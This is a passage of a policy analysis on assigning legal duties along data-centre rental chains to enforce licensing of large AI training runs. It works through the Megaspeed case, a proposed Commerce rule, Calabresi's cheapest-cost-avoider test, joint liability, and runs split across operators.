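However, covering more kinds of cloud service would still leave out the landlord, which offers none of them, and might leave out some lessors. IAPS treats renting bare-metal servers as infrastructure as a service, but NIST's definition of cloud computing includes pooled resources and on-demand self-service. A company that leases 2,248 particular servers to one customer for three years could argue that it offers neither.

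The Senate's definition of the customer may also be too narrow. As IAPS describes it, the definition covers entities located or headquartered in China or subject to Chinese jurisdiction. Apex is a Singapore company, so the government might have to show that Chinese jurisdiction extends to it. Section 744.24 avoids this argument because its test is based on the ultimate parent.

A licensing law could define operators by what they control, which would avoid disputes about cloud terminology. It could cover anyone who can switch on a cluster above a certain size or decide who logs in to it, and set separate, lighter duties for whoever supplies the building.

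### Each company checks its direct customer

The simplest way to divide the duty is to make every company check the next one in the chain. Each company already contracts with its customer and can ask for documents before signing, so none has to investigate strangers in another country.

In Megaspeed's chain, however, all these checks could succeed without anyone asking about a training licence. DayOne would check Speedmatrix. Speedmatrix's direct customer may sometimes have been its sister company in Singapore, since the records include about $300 million of cloud-service agreements between Megaspeed's Malaysian and Singaporean companies. The Singaporean company would check Apex and find a genuine subsidiary of a well-known group. If Apex then gave another company access, only Apex would have to ask what that company was doing.

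Lawmakers could improve this rule by requiring the licence number, or a declaration that none is necessary, to accompany the computing power through every contract. Even so, the information would have to survive each sale. If there are four sales and each company independently has a 90% chance of passing it on correctly, it reaches the other end only about two times in three:

0.9^4 ≈ 66%

A dishonest company in the middle could lower that to zero. The licence number is therefore useful only if the company that switches on the servers can confirm it directly with the regulator.

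### The upstream company answers for its resellers

The Commerce Department proposed a stricter rule on foreign cloud customers in 2024. An American cloud company would have had to ensure that each foreign reseller ran its own programme for identifying customers, and to give the department a copy within ten days of a request. If evidence showed that a reseller was not following its programme, the cloud company would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

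The proposal treated training runs in a similar way. The reseller would have had to report a large run to the cloud company within 15 days, and the cloud company to pass the report to the department within 30 days of the transaction. This would have been a poor way to stop a run, because a cluster the size of Pell's could complete a third of its work before the government heard about it.

The cloud company was answerable for the reseller's procedures, but not automatically for every customer the reseller accepted. This limit is sensible because Harrow can read a reseller's manual, test some of its files and demand corrections, but it cannot repeat every interview. The threat of losing its supply also gives the reseller a good reason to co-operate, even in a country where the regulator has no power.

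The proposal would not have helped with Megaspeed, because no American cloud company was involved. Aivres is American but sold the servers outright. A treaty could extend the same duty to operators in every member country, though it would have to specify who counts as upstream. The landlord is upstream of everyone else who uses the building but knows the least about the customers. The duty should begin with the company that controls the servers, which in this chain would be Speedmatrix.

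A company might try to avoid the duty by adding another subsidiary between itself and the customer. The law should treat companies under common control as one operator, so that Speedmatrix could not satisfy its duty by checking its sister company.

### The company that can prevent the breach most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a more general test in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and preventing them. One way is to hold the "cheapest cost avoider" liable, the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff asked which party was better placed to weigh those costs and act on its decision.

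In a rental chain, the company with the information and the company able to act on it may be different. A reseller knows the developer's name, while a bare-metal lessor can keep the servers off. The cheapest check may also be a bad one. Suppose the reseller can check a licence for $100 but misses 20% of unlicensed developers, perhaps because it wants the commission. The lessor has to spend $20,000 to get past the reseller and identify the developer, but misses only 5%. If 0.5% of orders are unlicensed and an unlicensed run does $10 billion of damage on average, the costs per order are:

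| Company that checks | Cost of the check | Expected damage from missed runs | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reseller | $100 | $10 million | About $10 million |
| Bare-metal lessor | $20,000 | $2.5 million | About $2.5 million |

The lessor is by far the cheaper avoider, even though its check costs 200 times more than the other check. For a small cluster that could not cross the threshold, the expected damage would be close to zero, so neither check would be worthwhile.

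Calabresi's test, applied to Megaspeed's chain, again points to the group that controlled the servers. That group had Apex's contract and could decide when to provide access. The landlord could have cut the power, but it would have needed much more information to know when to do so.

A court might apply the test only after a training run had taken place. Speedmatrix could then claim that Aivres should have asked more questions, and Aivres could point to the landlord. Each company would have some reason to hope that a judge would blame another. Lawmakers should therefore make the comparison themselves and name the responsible type of operator in advance. They would have to revisit that decision if, for example, chips could reliably verify licences on their own.

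### Joint liability and recovery by contract

Under joint liability, the authority would not have to choose among landlords, server lessors and resellers. It could collect the whole penalty from any company in the chain, and that company could recover the money from whoever was at fault. The companies would then write contracts to decide who bears the loss.

Banks and investors can make a data centre landlord in Southeast Asia care who its tenants are without any new legal duty. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Citigroup and JPMorgan added US chip-export terms to a loan for Bridge. DayOne's plans for a US stock market listing are on hold, and Faisal reports that the company may try again only if it removes every link to Megaspeed.

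This pressure also tempts landlords to drop a tenant on suspicion alone. Speedmatrix's 18 megawatts were less than 1% of DayOne's contracted capacity. At the price in YTL's agreement, about $1.3 million per megawatt each year, the lease would bring in about $24 million annually. Dropping a tenant of that size to gain the approval of lenders and investors would lose DayOne little revenue, whether or not the tenant had done anything wrong. After the blacklisting, Malaysia advised data centres not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). With such a list, landlords at least know which companies the government means.

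Joint liability would put far too much of the risk on landlords. Pell's 60,000 chips would need about 84 megawatts, which would cost about $31 million for 100 days at YTL's price. The maximum export-control penalty of $576 million is almost 19 times that amount. A landlord facing that penalty could refuse AI tenants or demand access to their systems, which would create privacy problems.

A penalty this large would also make it hard for small resellers to find a supplier. If a reseller worth $30 million caused the breach, it could repay the lessor at most $30 million of the $576 million, leaving the lessor to cover $546 million. With a one in ten chance of punishment, the lessor's expected loss would be about $55 million, more than the $50 million profit Harrow made from Pell. The lessor would want a large deposit or insurance, which most small resellers could not provide.

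A fairer version would make only any reseller and the company that controls the servers jointly liable. A landlord would face a separate penalty, limited by its rent, if it failed to ask for a licence or ignored an order to cut the power. The law should also prevent a company that knowingly hosted an unlicensed run from recovering its penalty from anyone else.

The order to cut the power would need a much shorter deadline than a normal lease allows. DayOne planned to end its relationship with Speedmatrix within 90 days, according to Faisal, but the capacity in the $1.1 billion agreement could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 76 days.

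### A run divided between two operators

None of the four rules works well if a developer splits a run between two unrelated operators and stays below the threshold at each. Suppose each operator performs half of a 1.1 × 10^26-operation run. If each checks its direct customer, it will identify the right company and correctly conclude that the amount it supplies needs no licence. Neither operator is upstream of the other, so joint liability would make each responsible for a contract it had never seen, with no agreement under which to recover the money.

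Calabresi's test is more useful if a single reseller bought the capacity from both operators. The reseller would know the full amount and should be responsible for adding it up. If the developer dealt with each operator separately, the developer could report the total most easily, but it is also the one trying to avoid the rule, so the authority needs an independent way to learn about the capacity from the other operator.

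The operators might notice signs that a training run is split between data centres. The two halves have to exchange data, so a landlord or lessor may see a customer order an unusually large connection to a competitor's data centre. That would be a reasonable red flag, though the connection may only carry backups.

The regulator could add up the computing capacity itself. It could require whoever controls the servers to report any customer renting enough capacity for 10^25 operations, a tenth of the licensing threshold, and to name the customer's real owners. In this example, each operator would report 5.5 × 10^25 operations, and the regulator would see that the total required a licence. The developer would need at least 12 operators to keep every share below the reporting level. Operators would not have to exchange customer lists, which would avoid the antitrust problem that Egan and Heim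 identified.

A lower reporting threshold would also cover many lawful customers, such as companies running finished models. The reports should therefore be short and not require the operator to stop serving anyone. An operator that had reported accurately would be liable for the other operator's half only if it knew about the plan or ignored a warning from the regulator.
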